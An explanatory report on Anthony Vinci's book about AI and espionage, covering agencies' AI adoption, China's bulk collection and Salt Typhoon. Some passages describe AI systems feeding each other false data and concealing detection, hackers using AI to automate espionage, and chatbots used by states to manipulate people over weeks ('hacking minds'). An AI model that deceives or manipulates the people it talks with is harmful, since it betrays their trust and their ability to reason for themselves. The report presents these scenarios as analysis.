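# Anthony Vinci's "The Fourth Intelligence Revolution": argument and reception

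## What does the book argue, and who wrote it?

*The Fourth Intelligence Revolution: The Future of Espionage and the Battle to Save America* is a 2025 book by Anthony Vinci, a former American intelligence officer and technology executive. Vinci argues that artificial intelligence and rivalry with China are changing espionage as much as the Second World War, the Cold War and the 9/11 attacks did. He says US intelligence agencies still concentrate on military and political secrets, while China also targets companies, laboratories and private individuals. Meanwhile, he says, machines are taking over work that spies and analysts used to do. He wants the agencies to hand much of that work to AI and to widen what they watch. Because no agency can fully protect people, he also wants citizens to learn to think like intelligence officers.

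Henry Holt published the 352-page book on 28 October 2025. Vinci wrote it for people who do not follow the subject, and in Deborah Kalb's *Q&A with Anthony Vinci* (2025) he called it "sort of a user's guide for our intelligence community". According to the publisher's description on Barnes & Noble's page for *The Fourth Intelligence Revolution*, its subjects include economic espionage (the secret collection of commercial, financial or technological information for a state's advantage), the gathering of genetic data, and information operations (organised attempts by a state or group to influence what people believe or do).

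### The author and his company

Vinci signed up after 9/11, in his twenties, as a case officer, whose job is to find, assess and recruit human sources. On the Council on Foreign Relations panel *New Frontiers in Intelligence*, he said he had been "a paid criminal" because he broke other countries' laws and persuaded their most trusted people to commit treason. The officers who trained him had learned the trade during the Cold War, but he told Ken Miller, host of the defence podcast *From the Crows' Nest*, that his work in Iraq was quite different because he was pursuing terrorists and insurgents in a war zone. He then left to run a technology company.

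He came back as the first chief technology officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and other imagery, and served from 2017 to 2019. Robert Cardillo, the director who hired him, told the Council panel that he wanted to disrupt a sense of comfort at the agency that he thought was "a bit false and somewhat dangerous". NGA then had fewer than ten full-time data scientists and, by Vinci's account, was losing about a quarter of them a year. Vinci proposed a staff of 85. Cardillo recalled that some employees pictured Vinci with a dark cloak and a scythe, coming to get rid of all the humans in the building.

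The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes Vinci's career in its profile *Anthony Vinci*. He has been a managing director at the investment firm Cerberus and a member of the core management team at the hedge fund Bridgewater, and he is an adjunct senior fellow at the Center. He is also co-founder and chief executive of Vico, a venture-backed AI company that serves decision-makers in finance and national security.

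Vinci stands to make money if intelligence agencies follow his advice to automate analysis with AI, because his company, Vico, does exactly that. He is open about this, telling Kalb, "I am putting into practice what I preach in the book." He added that he had tried to do the same at NGA before the technology was ready, so his conviction probably predates the company. Still, he is a more reliable source on the agencies he worked in than on how soon machines will match their analysts or how well his own product forecasts events.

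### The agencies and the intelligence cycle

Deborah Barger, a senior intelligence officer, sets out the legal definitions in *Toward a Revolution in Intelligence Affairs* (2005), a report she wrote at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Foreign intelligence is information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organisations and people. Counterintelligence is protection against other countries' spying, sabotage and assassinations. The US government agencies and offices that work on either one make up the intelligence community.

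A few of them matter for Vinci's argument. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) runs human sources abroad and analyses material of every kind. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications and other signals. NGA works on imagery, much of it from satellites that the National Reconnaissance Office acquires and launches. The Defense Intelligence Agency serves the military. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is mainly a law-enforcement body, but it also hunts spies and terrorists inside the United States.

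Intelligence officers describe their work as a cycle. Someone in government needs to know, say, how many missiles a rival has, and managers assign an agency to find out. The agency collects photographs, intercepted messages or reports from spies. Specialists make the material usable, for instance by translating it, and analysts work out what it means. The agency then delivers the answer, which usually prompts another question. *Perspectives and Opportunities in Intelligence for U.S. Leaders* (Weinbaum, Parachini and colleagues, 2018) uses the trade's names for the steps: tasking, collection, processing, exploitation and dissemination.

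Cardillo, who started as an imagery analyst in 1983, remembered when every step of the process was top secret: someone with clearance asked a question, a satellite took a picture, and the answer went back to that person alone. Open-source intelligence, which draws on information anyone may lawfully obtain, has ended the monopoly of that secret process. Cardillo now estimates that at least 80 per cent of geospatial information is openly available.

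### Four revolutions

Vinci calls it a revolution when intelligence fundamentally changes in what it does, whom it targets, how the process works and who takes part. On the Council on Foreign Relations panel and in the podcast, he counted four revolutions, each a response to a new enemy.

The first revolution came with the Second World War. Americans had used spies since George Washington's day, but mainly in wartime and without any central agency. President Franklin Roosevelt and William Donovan set up the Office of Strategic Services (OSS) against Germany and Japan. It combined secret operations, research and analysis, and reported to the president, not only to generals. Vinci calls it the "big bang" of American intelligence. He described the organisation as what was new, and named no particular technology for this period in either conversation.

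The Soviet Union and its security service, the KGB, drove the second revolution. The United States closed the OSS right after the war, then found that it needed permanent, professional agencies of its own to compete with the KGB. Congress created the CIA in 1947, and the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency followed. The characteristic technology, at least in Cardillo's field, was the spy satellite, which the government owned, operated and kept secret.

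Al-Qaeda forced the third revolution. It could not match American military power, so it attacked civilians, spread itself across a loose network and used the internet and mobile phones to hold the network together. The agencies had to master the same technology, and officials pressed them to share what they knew. Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which the Center for Public Integrity traces to the failures before the attacks. The Act created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the agencies. Vinci also dates the intelligence community itself to this period, with parts of the Treasury and the FBI sitting beside the CIA. That is too late, because Barger already lists elements of both as members when describing the law before the 2004 Act.

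Vinci calls the present change the fourth intelligence revolution and attributes it to China and AI. He says China avoids a direct contest with American power and competes by stealing technology and collecting data on a mass scale. In a passage of the book that Miller read aloud on *From the Crows' Nest*, Vinci writes that AI "changes the nature of intelligence at a fundamental level" and looks ahead to machines that spy on other machines. He uses "democratization of intelligence" to mean that ordinary people both become targets of spying and gain tools to do intelligence work themselves. According to the Hudson Institute's summary of *The Fourth Intelligence Revolution* (2025), Vinci concludes that America can overcome these threats only by democratizing intelligence.

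The first three periods each have an institution: the OSS, the CIA and the Director of National Intelligence. The fourth has only Vinci's proposal for an effort across the whole of society. Cardillo, who admires the book, told the Council panel that he had lived through the second and third revolutions and hoped to live through the fourth, if the book could "kick us into gear". The phrase "fourth intelligence revolution" therefore refers both to a change in threats and tools that is under way and to a reform that Vinci would like to see, and evidence for the change does not by itself support the reform.

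### Did Cold War secrecy let al-Qaeda through?

Vinci explains the shift from the second period to the third by arguing that the old system "worked too well". He says Cold War agencies became so good at compartmenting secrets, or restricting each one to the few people who needed it, that the CIA and the FBI did not talk to each other and failed to stop al-Qaeda.

The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks and reported in 2004, documented an episode that fits this almost exactly. In January 2000 the CIA followed Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the hijackers, to a gathering in Kuala Lumpur and learned that he held a US visa. On 11 June 2001 a CIA analyst and an FBI analyst met in New York with FBI agents who were investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of the warship USS *Cole*. According to the Commission, the agents looked at surveillance photographs from Kuala Lumpur and wanted to know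 why they had been taken. The CIA analyst knew about the visa and knew that Mihdhar's companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles, but he volunteered nothing. He later told investigators that he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. The FBI analyst had found NSA reports on the planning of the gathering, but believed she could not share their contents with criminal investigators. Two days after the meeting Mihdhar received a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

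In *How to Do It?*, the chapter on reorganising the government, the 9/11 commissioners blamed the "need to know" rule, rejected the Cold War assumptions behind it and complained of "overclassification and excessive compartmentation". The chapter supports Vinci's argument so far. But in *The 9/11 Commission Report*, a piece for the Jamestown Foundation, a former CIA officer objected that agencies have good reason to guard their reports, because a single unusual detail can identify the person who supplied it.

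The commissioners thought secrecy was only part of the problem. Phrases like "information sharing", they wrote, describe "the symptoms, not the disease". In their view, the disease was that nobody was in charge of a case, with the power to get information from anywhere in government, assign the work and check that it was done. Several of the worst lapses happened where compartmentation was not an obstacle. In March 2000, people in the CIA's Bin Ladin unit opened the cable about Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles and took no action. The NSA could have identified Hazmi from its own database, but, as the Commission put it in *Foresight—and Hindsight*, "it waited to be asked". In August 2001 an FBI analyst kept an experienced criminal investigator out of the search for Mihdhar because she misunderstood the rules; the NSA had approved giving him its information. That same month the immigration service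 arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student with jihadist beliefs whom the FBI was investigating. The CIA's director heard about the arrest in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but he took it for an FBI matter and raised it with no one at the FBI or the White House.

One of the commissioners' findings contradicts "worked too well". In the decades after Pearl Harbor, American analysts had developed methods for anticipating a surprise attack, mostly by the Soviet Union. They imagined how the enemy might strike, listed the telltale signs, collected information on those signs and prepared defences. The commissioners found no evidence that anyone regularly used these methods on al-Qaeda, except for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The methods, they wrote, "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried".

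Vinci's longer account is better than his slogan. He also told Miller that the agencies had not kept up, still thought mainly about nation states and had very few people working on counterterrorism. Amy Zegart, a political scientist at the Hoover Institution, takes a similar view in *Spying Blind*. She identifies 11 missed opportunities at the CIA and 12 at the FBI, and asks why such agencies find it hard to adapt. Between the Soviet collapse and 9/11, at least 12 high-level groups examined the intelligence community and recommended reforms, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government.

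If secrecy was the main fault, the remedy is wider sharing, which Vinci now wants to extend to companies, non-profits and individuals. But if the main fault was that nobody was in charge, adding thousands of participants could make it worse. The 9/11 Commission saw a hint of this in 2004. Officials had begun to circulate practically every reported threat, however dubious, and the work of coordinating the effort had multiplied.

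### Earlier calls for a revolution

Others made similar diagnoses well before Vinci. William Nolte, a senior intelligence official, wrote of a "revolution in intelligence affairs" in *Keeping Pace with the Revolution in Military Affairs*, his article on the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and Barger built her RAND report around the phrase. She wrote that more than 20 official commissions and boards had attempted reform since 1947, but few had changed much because reformers fixed the last failure instead of preparing for new conditions. She wanted agencies that could keep changing on their own, which would require a workforce willing to question the status quo and a regular procedure for testing new ideas. Like Vinci, she thought that the agencies' Cold War charters might no longer fit and that outsiders should take part in the debate. But she treats 1945 to 1956 as a previous revolution, a period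 that begins as Vinci's first revolution ends.

Barger and Vinci disagree about the main threat. Barger wrote that nation states and future rivals of equal strength were no longer America's "primary concern", and she worried about terrorists and lone fanatics with weapons of mass destruction. Twenty years later, Vinci is again most concerned about a rival state. The complaint that the agencies are stuck in the Cold War has therefore persisted even though the threat has changed completely. The agencies may really have stayed the same, or the complaint may be vague enough to fit any enemy.

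Zegart's later work is closer to Vinci's. In their *Foreign Affairs* article *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms*, she and Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, argued that AI and other technologies were "eroding traditional U.S. intelligence advantages" and that the agencies faced "another moment of reckoning". Zegart develops the case in her 2022 book of the same name, where she calls the agencies "woefully unprepared", as quoted in Nalonie Tyrrell's 2025 review of the book. She attributes this to stronger adversaries, too much data, technology that erodes secrecy, and weak ties to Silicon Valley. In an interview for the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, Zegart compared the moment to 9/11 and said that threats now move "at the speed of networks, not the speed of bureaucracy".

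Much of Vinci's diagnosis is already there. He goes further on AI, which he expects to do analysts' jobs as well as sort their data, and he gives citizens a much larger role. Gregory Treverton, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, anticipated that role to some extent in *A Revolution in Intelligence Affairs?*, where he wrote that counterintelligence must now protect the institutions of society at large, "dot.com, not just dot.gov". Treverton called Barger's report seminal and cited an essay on the coming revolution that Vinci had published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020. He had heard such talk for a generation, and it reminded him of an old joke that Brazil was the country of the future and always would be. This time he thought the revolution might happen if the agencies were agile enough, which he called "a big 'if'".

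## How does Vinci expect AI to change intelligence work?

Vinci expects AI to take over most of what intelligence officers do now. He also thinks intelligence will increasingly go to machines instead of people, and that spies will try to deceive those machines. He argued this in a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* essay, and his claims have become bolder since.

### AI at each step of the cycle

In 2026 Vinci discussed the book with Michael Allen on the podcast *NatSec Matters*. He said that the agencies are building AI into every part of the intelligence cycle and that America and its adversaries will eventually use AI spies, according to Small Wars Journal's summary of the conversation, *The New Era of Global Espionage* (2026). Officials and former officers have described in more detail what AI does, or could do, at each step.

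In *Emergent Intelligence*, Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) expect people to do most of the tasking, the first step of the intelligence cycle, at first. Grunspan is a retired CIA officer and her co-authors are strategists at the agency, though they do not speak for it. They foresee AI first taking over repetitive work, then helping officers develop hypotheses, and finally monitoring world events and finding opportunities to influence adversaries without waiting for instructions. In that last phase, AI would in effect set some of its own tasks. Collection, analysis and dissemination would run at the same time instead of one after another, while people would keep oversight and make the final decisions.

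In collection, the director of the National Reconnaissance Office wants AI to help protect its spy satellites and monitor adversaries (NRO, 2026). For human spying, Mulligan (2026) suggests in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that a case officer could give a model a source's social media posts and the agency's cables about him. The model would advise on what to wear to the next meeting, which topics to avoid and what objections to expect. Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, also proposes that an AI handle the first contact with "walk-ins", strangers who turn up offering secrets. A few become valuable sources, but most are deranged, lying or planted by the other side.

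The agencies most obviously need help with processing. In *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp* (2026), NGA's director told a House subcommittee that the data her agency takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. NGA analysts already use computer vision, including tools from the military's Maven programme, to detect objects in images and decide what to look at first. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* quotes her deputy, who wants AI to get some information to analysts in minutes instead of hours. The article adds that algorithms still cannot interpret context as human analysts do.

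The CIA plans to use AI "coworkers" in analysis. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech that they will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026).

NGA has also automated some dissemination. In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, said the agency now puts a template reading "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) around AI-generated products. According to the trade publication Breaking Defense, he said that no human hands took part in "that particular template and that particular dissemination". Vinci made a broader claim to Kalb, that the agency was publishing reports which "no human hands have touched".

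### Machines as customers and targets

In all these cases AI serves people, but Vinci's 2020 essay went further. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a discussion of the essay with Vinci and Cardillo, and described a future in which machines are also "intelligence consumers, decision-makers, and targets of intelligence operations".

The idea makes most sense on a battlefield. Vinci told Kalb that the military will soon fight mainly with drones and other autonomous systems, too fast for people to keep up. A drone needs the position of an air-defence battery within seconds and in a form its software can read, not a written briefing. Once machines act on intelligence, an enemy can gain as much by deceiving them as by deceiving a general.

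In an example from Vinci's essay, an AI system has to judge whether an enemy is preparing for war, while the enemy's AI system feeds it false data. The first system detects the deception and hides that it has detected it.

The first system hides its discovery because false data show what the enemy wants the other side to believe, and they stay useful for as long as they keep coming. If the system blocked them, the enemy would notice and try another route. But to keep up the pretence, the government that owns the first system may have to act as though the trick had worked, perhaps by leaving troops in barracks when it would rather move them. It also has to work out which of its other data are false, and it may throw out real warnings along with the fakes.

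Mulligan describes a similar problem with telephone calls. If a country uses AI to generate ten fake calls for every real one worth intercepting, and eavesdroppers can't tell them apart, listening in may do more harm than good. Mulligan's solution is a human source, who may know whether a call took place even without knowing what was said.

Hackers mounted a cruder attack on the agencies' computers in 2026. They used an AI-powered tool, and investigators were looking at possible Chinese involvement, according to Israel National News' *Cyberattack breaches CIA and two other US intelligence agencies* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* story. Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI* says the target was an unclassified system on which analysts examine open-source intelligence. Officials reportedly said the attack did not affect classified systems.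 The attack fits part of Vinci's prediction, since the hackers used AI against a system for intelligence analysis. But both accounts describe a break-in, and neither mentions anyone feeding the system false data to mislead it.

### The analogy with share trading

Vinci's main argument for adopting AI quickly is an analogy with finance, which he repeated to Kalb. Traders once read everything they could about a company before buying its shares. Around the 1980s, hedge funds began to realise that computers could take in all that information and trade better and faster. Their competitors had to adopt the same methods to keep up. Vinci thinks intelligence has reached the same point, because there is too much data, events move too fast and America's adversaries are adopting AI too.

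The point about competition is sound, because even an agency that trusts its analysts more than AI has to worry about a rival that can read a thousand times as many intercepted messages.

The analogy fails because intelligence analysts get slower and less reliable feedback than traders. A trading program's owners soon find out whether it made money, and they can test it on decades of past prices before they risk any. An analyst who predicts an invasion may wait years to learn whether the prediction was right. If the government acts on the warning and the invader backs down, a correct forecast looks like a mistake. Other questions, such as what a foreign leader privately intended, may never be answered. An intelligence agency could therefore rely on a bad model for years without finding out, while a fund with a bad model loses money until it drops the model or closes.

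Mulligan draws a different lesson from another kind of market, racetracks where gamblers bet against one another. The most successful gamblers used to be experienced horseplayers who could spot a subtly injured horse. In the 1980s, gamblers with data and statistical models beat them and made enormous profits. Now every serious gambler has such models, so the odds already reflect their predictions. Mulligan says the remaining advantage comes increasingly from instinct, though he gives no figures for this. If he is right, AI will be indispensable to intelligence agencies but will give none of them a lasting lead, and they will again compete on what their people can find out.

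### Going "all in"

Vinci recommends that US intelligence agencies "go all in" on AI. According to Small Wars Journal, he thinks AI should be responsible for collection, processing, analysis and dissemination, rather than assisting the people who do those jobs. Humans would mainly do quality control, with senior analysts checking the AI's work as they now check the work of junior analysts.

If machines do the work on which juniors learn, it is unclear where senior analysts will come from. Vinci addressed this problem on the Council on Foreign Relations panel by comparing AI to calculators. Schools still teach long division, he said, so that children learn the basics and can go on to higher mathematics. Similarly, agencies may have to train people in analysis even when AI does most of it better, because a president will still need someone to explain what is going on and why.

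But Vinci's senior analysts would have to check the AI's answers, which nobody has to do with a calculator. That may be harder than checking a junior's draft. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight, and that the models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. A supervisor can ask a junior how he reached a conclusion, and learns over time whose work needs a closer look. And if AI produces ten times as many reports, the same reviewers have a tenth of the time for each.

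The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that a finished report usually leaves out the alternatives an analyst considered and the biases he weighed in his sources. With AI, an analyst could record each step, and the agency could deliver a searchable log instead of a summary. A reviewer could then check the reasoning as well as the conclusion, if the log reflects how the system actually reached that conclusion.

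In public, the agencies promise a more modest change than Vinci wants. Ellis said that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". Bredenkamp told an industry conference that AI "does not replace human judgment. It amplifies it", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). This difference may not last. Software that helps draft key judgments, the main conclusions of an intelligence report, is already doing some of the thinking. Ellis also expects CIA officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade, which is close to Vinci's plan.

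### Can machines match human analysts?

In his 2020 essay, Vinci thought machines were unlikely to match human creativity soon. Five years later, on the Council panel, he said he "did used to think that" but the technology had moved very fast. He now thought AI was already creative and expected it to have intuition "in the near term, at some level". He predicted tools that would do "essentially all of the aspects of intelligence".

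The other panellists disagreed. Rebecca Weiner, who runs intelligence and counterterrorism at the New York City Police Department, hoped that AI would help with the volume of information. But she doubted that within a year or two, or maybe five, it would begin to displace analysts' judgement or the human work of discerning whether someone means to carry out an attack. She described hoax threats on election day in 2025 that came with sophisticated-looking Islamic State propaganda. Her staff dismissed the propaganda because it contained al-Qaeda material, which no real Islamic State magazine would print. This is a good example of expertise, but it depends on facts about the two groups that an AI system could also use.

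At NGA, Cardillo wanted machines to answer what, where and when, and people to answer why and what's next. He also recalled that after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, a chess master working with a computer was better than either alone. That was true for some years, but chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds very little.

Forecasting contests offer a partial test because they provide clear feedback, which intelligence work usually lacks. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a cup open to people and bots. On 20 August 2026, a bot led the summer contest, with people in second and third place and two more bots behind them, according to a leaderboard the forecaster Robert de Neufville reproduced in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

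Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero is a tie. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap is too small to show that the professionals were better, because two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94 per cent of the time by chance. Individually, though, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so choosing the right ones mattered a great deal. An agency that kept no record of which systems had been right could easily rely on the wrong ones.

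De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later he judged that they were close.

Vinci's prediction has therefore held up better than Weiner's doubts, at least for forecasting. "What's next" is one of the questions Cardillo reserved for people, and on Metaculus the best machines now answer it about as well as professionals do. But the contests are easier than intelligence work in some ways, because the organisers write the questions, the answers become public, and forecasters rarely face a hostile government trying to mislead them. The results also don't bear on Weiner's other doubt, about discerning one person's intentions.

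### Will human sources still matter?

Sir Richard Dearlove, a former chief of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, defended human spying when he interviewed Vinci in *Why AI Is Making Espionage Much More Dangerous* (2026), an episode of the podcast One Decision. He said that talking directly to the man planning the attack or building the system is still very valuable, however formidable the technology.

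Vinci agreed and went further. He replied that human sources may become the most valuable kind, because an agency can get around automated defences by recruiting the person who developed the technology. He also thought fakes might become so common that people would trust only those they had met face to face. In that case agencies would need "many more case officers", who would have to speak the source's language instead of relying on automatic translation. Together, his forecasts imply that machines will do most of the analysts' work while the number of case officers grows.

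Mulligan supports this with an economic argument. As AI makes satellite imagery and other technical collection cheap, every country will have it, and an extra piece of information from a human source will be worth more by comparison. His examples of what only a person might supply include a foreign leader's intentions and files on a computer with no network connection.

AI also makes such sources harder to run. Mulligan expects facial recognition and small drones to follow known intelligence officers around the clock and flag anyone the officers pass in the street. Dishonest sources can use a language model to invent plausible reports and fake supporting documents. Mulligan and Vinci differ over how officers should respond. Vinci thinks the days of running a source with "a dinner tab and chalk" are practically over, while Mulligan expects old methods to become more useful. One is the dead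 drop, in which a spy leaves material in a hidden place for someone else to collect. Mulligan argues that a surveillance system can investigate every paper cup dropped by a known intelligence officer but not every cup dropped in a city, so he expects agencies to depend more on officers with no visible link to their government.

### Are the agencies unprepared?

Vinci's experience at NGA supports his complaint that the agencies are unprepared, at least for the late 2010s. He wanted 85 data scientists, but with turnover at about 25 per cent a year, he would have had to replace about 21 of them annually, more than twice as many as he had at the start. Technology companies paid much better, so he recruited people by offering them unusual problems, such as how to detect submarines under water.

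The CIA's director has described a similar weakness there. Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, said that before he took over in 2025, the agency took up to 24 months to buy a new technology and at least nine more to assess its security, by which time the technology was out of date. He now aims to complete most purchases within six months and said the agency had made nearly 400 in half a year.

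Adoption has sped up. Ellis said the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says no human was involved in writing it, and that the agency plans to have AI co-workers in all its analytic platforms within two years. NGA has set up an office to bring in commercial technology faster. In May 2026, about nine years after Vinci arrived at NGA, Bredenkamp said it was finishing a "blueprint for becoming an AI first organization".

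These accounts come from officials who want their agencies to look modern, and a count of projects does not show how many analysts use the results. Still, the agencies do not appear to be ignoring AI in 2026. Vinci's criticism applies better to their pace and their reluctance to let machines do the whole job.

The agencies also depend on companies that may refuse to cooperate. In early 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, declined to lift restrictions on using its tools for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense One reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out the tools and that the company went to court. Ellis did not name Anthropic, but he said the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI and would buy from several suppliers.

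## Why does he think America could lose to China, and what should government do?

An American company can refuse its government's terms and fight them in court. Vinci told From the Crows' Nest that the Chinese Communist Party can use Chinese companies to compete with America in ways that Washington cannot copy. Yet by a rough estimate he gave in conversation, American agencies still devote about 90 per cent of their effort to political and military questions.

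### Collecting first and asking later

Vinci calls the American approach reconnaissance and the Chinese approach surveillance, according to Small Wars Journal. American agencies start with a question, collect information that might answer it, and are wary of violating their own citizens' privacy. China gathers whatever it can, including data about its own people, and looks for what is useful afterwards.

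He illustrates the difference with a story that circulates among intelligence officers, which he also tells in the book. Three countries want sand from a beach. The Americans launch a billion-dollar satellite to work out the sand's chemistry from space. The Russians send special forces by submarine at night to fetch a cupful. The Chinese send a thousand tourists, who lie on the beach all day, fly home and wring out their towels, and China ends up with the most sand. Vinci admits the story is "a little loose".

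China's method of collecting data in bulk used to have an obvious weakness, because people had to sort through it all. A spy service that stole the call records of a hundred million people could look up the names it already suspected, but it had too few analysts to study the rest. Starting with a specific question saved analysts' time, but that matters less once software can read everything and match one stolen collection against another. For instance, it might combine phone records with hospital bills to find officials who are short of money. Vinci expects AI to favour China because a spy service can use it to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the data was collected.

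AI also reduces the work needed to collect intelligence. Vinci cites an Anthropic report that Chinese hackers used its software to automate 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign.

The contrast between the two countries is too simple, though. The NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk for years, until Congress ended the programme in 2015. Chinese spying is also more professional than the anecdote suggests. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former American intelligence officer who studies Chinese espionage cases, told The Bureau that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy service, accounts for half of the cases and the army for almost 30 per cent. State companies, universities, front companies and amateur collectors account for the rest. Amateurs may be harder to catch, so their true share could be larger.

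Collecting everything also makes an intelligence service easy to feed with false data. But Vinci is right on the basic point that bulk data becomes more valuable as it gets easier to sort, and that a government with few privacy limits can hold more of it.

### Commercial and scientific secrets

Vinci says China has stolen intellectual property by hacking and used it to build up its economy and arms industry. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a report by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, also covers theft by employees and technology transfer disguised as collaboration. According to ITIF, Chinese subsidiaries and "consulting" fronts in the United States recruit American experts and pass their know-how to state-owned companies.

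In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on 14 counts of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Splice Today reports that he took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI infrastructure, including the design of its specialised chips, for companies with links to the Chinese state.

Vinci told Miller of reports that China has 100,000 people collecting open-source information on science and technology. Such collection is mostly legal. A study by CSET, the Georgetown research centre, gives the same figure but includes analysts and field operatives as well as collectors. William Hannas, who helped to found CSET, told a House panel that China itself had admitted to the number, according to The Washington Times (2023).

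The Chinese may also be using a broader definition of intelligence. CSET notes that Chinese has a single word, *qingbao*, for both intelligence and information, so some of the 100,000 may do work that Americans would assign to research librarians.

Even so, CSET describes the American counterpart as much smaller. It says American agencies use open sources mainly to support secret reporting, while China turns to them first. But the Chinese system rests on statutes going back to 1958 and helped the country develop nuclear weapons, so China began building this advantage during what Vinci calls the second revolution, long before modern AI. America could copy much of this system without stealing anything, and CSET recommends a national centre to analyse foreign science and technology.

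### Salt Typhoon and Huawei

Vinci's main example of bulk collection is Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials link to the Chinese government. Its campaign began in 2019, but the United States discovered it only in 2024. The group broke into at least nine American phone and broadband companies, including Verizon and AT&T. Vinci told One Decision that this gave China access to all Americans' telecommunications information.

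Officials have given very different numbers for how many Americans the Chinese hackers affected, partly because they were counting different things. One said early on that the hackers had taken many people's records, but probably not those of "every cell phone in the country" (The Nightly, *'Large number' of Americans' metadata stolen by Chinese, senior official confirms*). Michael Machtinger of the FBI's cyber division said they might have taken data on nearly every American (SC Media, *Almost all Americans likely compromised by Salt Typhoon, FBI official says*). In February 2026 an FBI official gave a firmer and much lower figure of "well over a million Americans directly" (Nextgov, *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data 'in perpetuity' for later attempts*, 2026). Fortune (2025) reported that the hackers targeted the calls and text messages of more than 100 Americans, including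 Donald Trump.

Vinci may therefore be right about how many people the hackers reached, but "all of it" is wrong. The FBI (2025) said in a public notice that the hackers stole call logs, a limited number of private communications, and some information covered by court-ordered requests from law enforcement. A call log shows who called whom and when, but not what they said.

It is also unclear whether China wanted ordinary people's records. Cynthia Kaiser, then a senior FBI cyber official, called the collection "seemingly indiscriminate", according to CyberScoop (2025), which fits Vinci's picture of a state that takes everything. But she later said that the hackers might have swept up ordinary Americans' data without planning to, The Independent reports. The official quoted by Nextgov presumes that China will keep the data either way and combine it with everything else it steals. That is the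 "sort it out later" method Vinci describes, even if nobody in Beijing planned it for this campaign.

Acting on a warning the government already had might have been a more useful defence against the Salt Typhoon hacks than better intelligence. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a report that the government's own cybersecurity agency commissioned in 2022 and kept from the public for four years. The report found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks. Senator Ron Wyden said that publishing it earlier would have given Congress time to impose security standards on phone companies and prevent the hacks. He may be too confident, because two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in through one of the main weaknesses the report identified, although they used that weakness for early reconnaissance.

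Vinci also warns about Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. He says China will put Huawei's products everywhere, use them to collect data as widely as possible, and sort it at home. He gave Miller no example of this, and the nearest recent evidence is about other companies. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a House investigation into three Chinese state-owned telecoms firms. It found that they had kept equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States despite federal crackdowns, which shows how hard it is to remove a foreign supplier once it is connected. One of the firms' networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, but this doesn't prove that the firm helped the hackers, because internet traffic crosses many companies' networks.

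### "Hacking minds"

Russia relied on American platforms to interfere in the 2016 election. Vinci compares the Russians to a parasite that reached millions of people through Facebook for a relatively small investment. TikTok worried him more because a Chinese company, ByteDance, owned the platform and could decide what its users saw. He told One Decision that China still controlled it.

That statement soon needed qualifying for TikTok's American business. A week after the interview came out on 15 January 2026, ByteDance completed a deal that put TikTok's US operations under a new joint venture. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX took 15 per cent each, and other investors hold the rest. The venture is responsible for American users' data, moderating content and retraining the recommendation algorithm, while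 ByteDance's side kept advertising and online shopping. China no longer has majority ownership through ByteDance, but ByteDance designed the algorithm, so Vinci still has some grounds for concern.

Vinci thinks chatbots will be more dangerous than any video feed. Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot would let a hostile state question a person, learn what they care about and adjust its argument over weeks, much as a case officer develops a source. Vinci calls this "hacking minds". He thinks a state could do it by owning the chatbot, as he says China owns DeepSeek, or by secretly taking over someone else's. He also expects influence through video games and educational software, where Chinese companies own large stakes.

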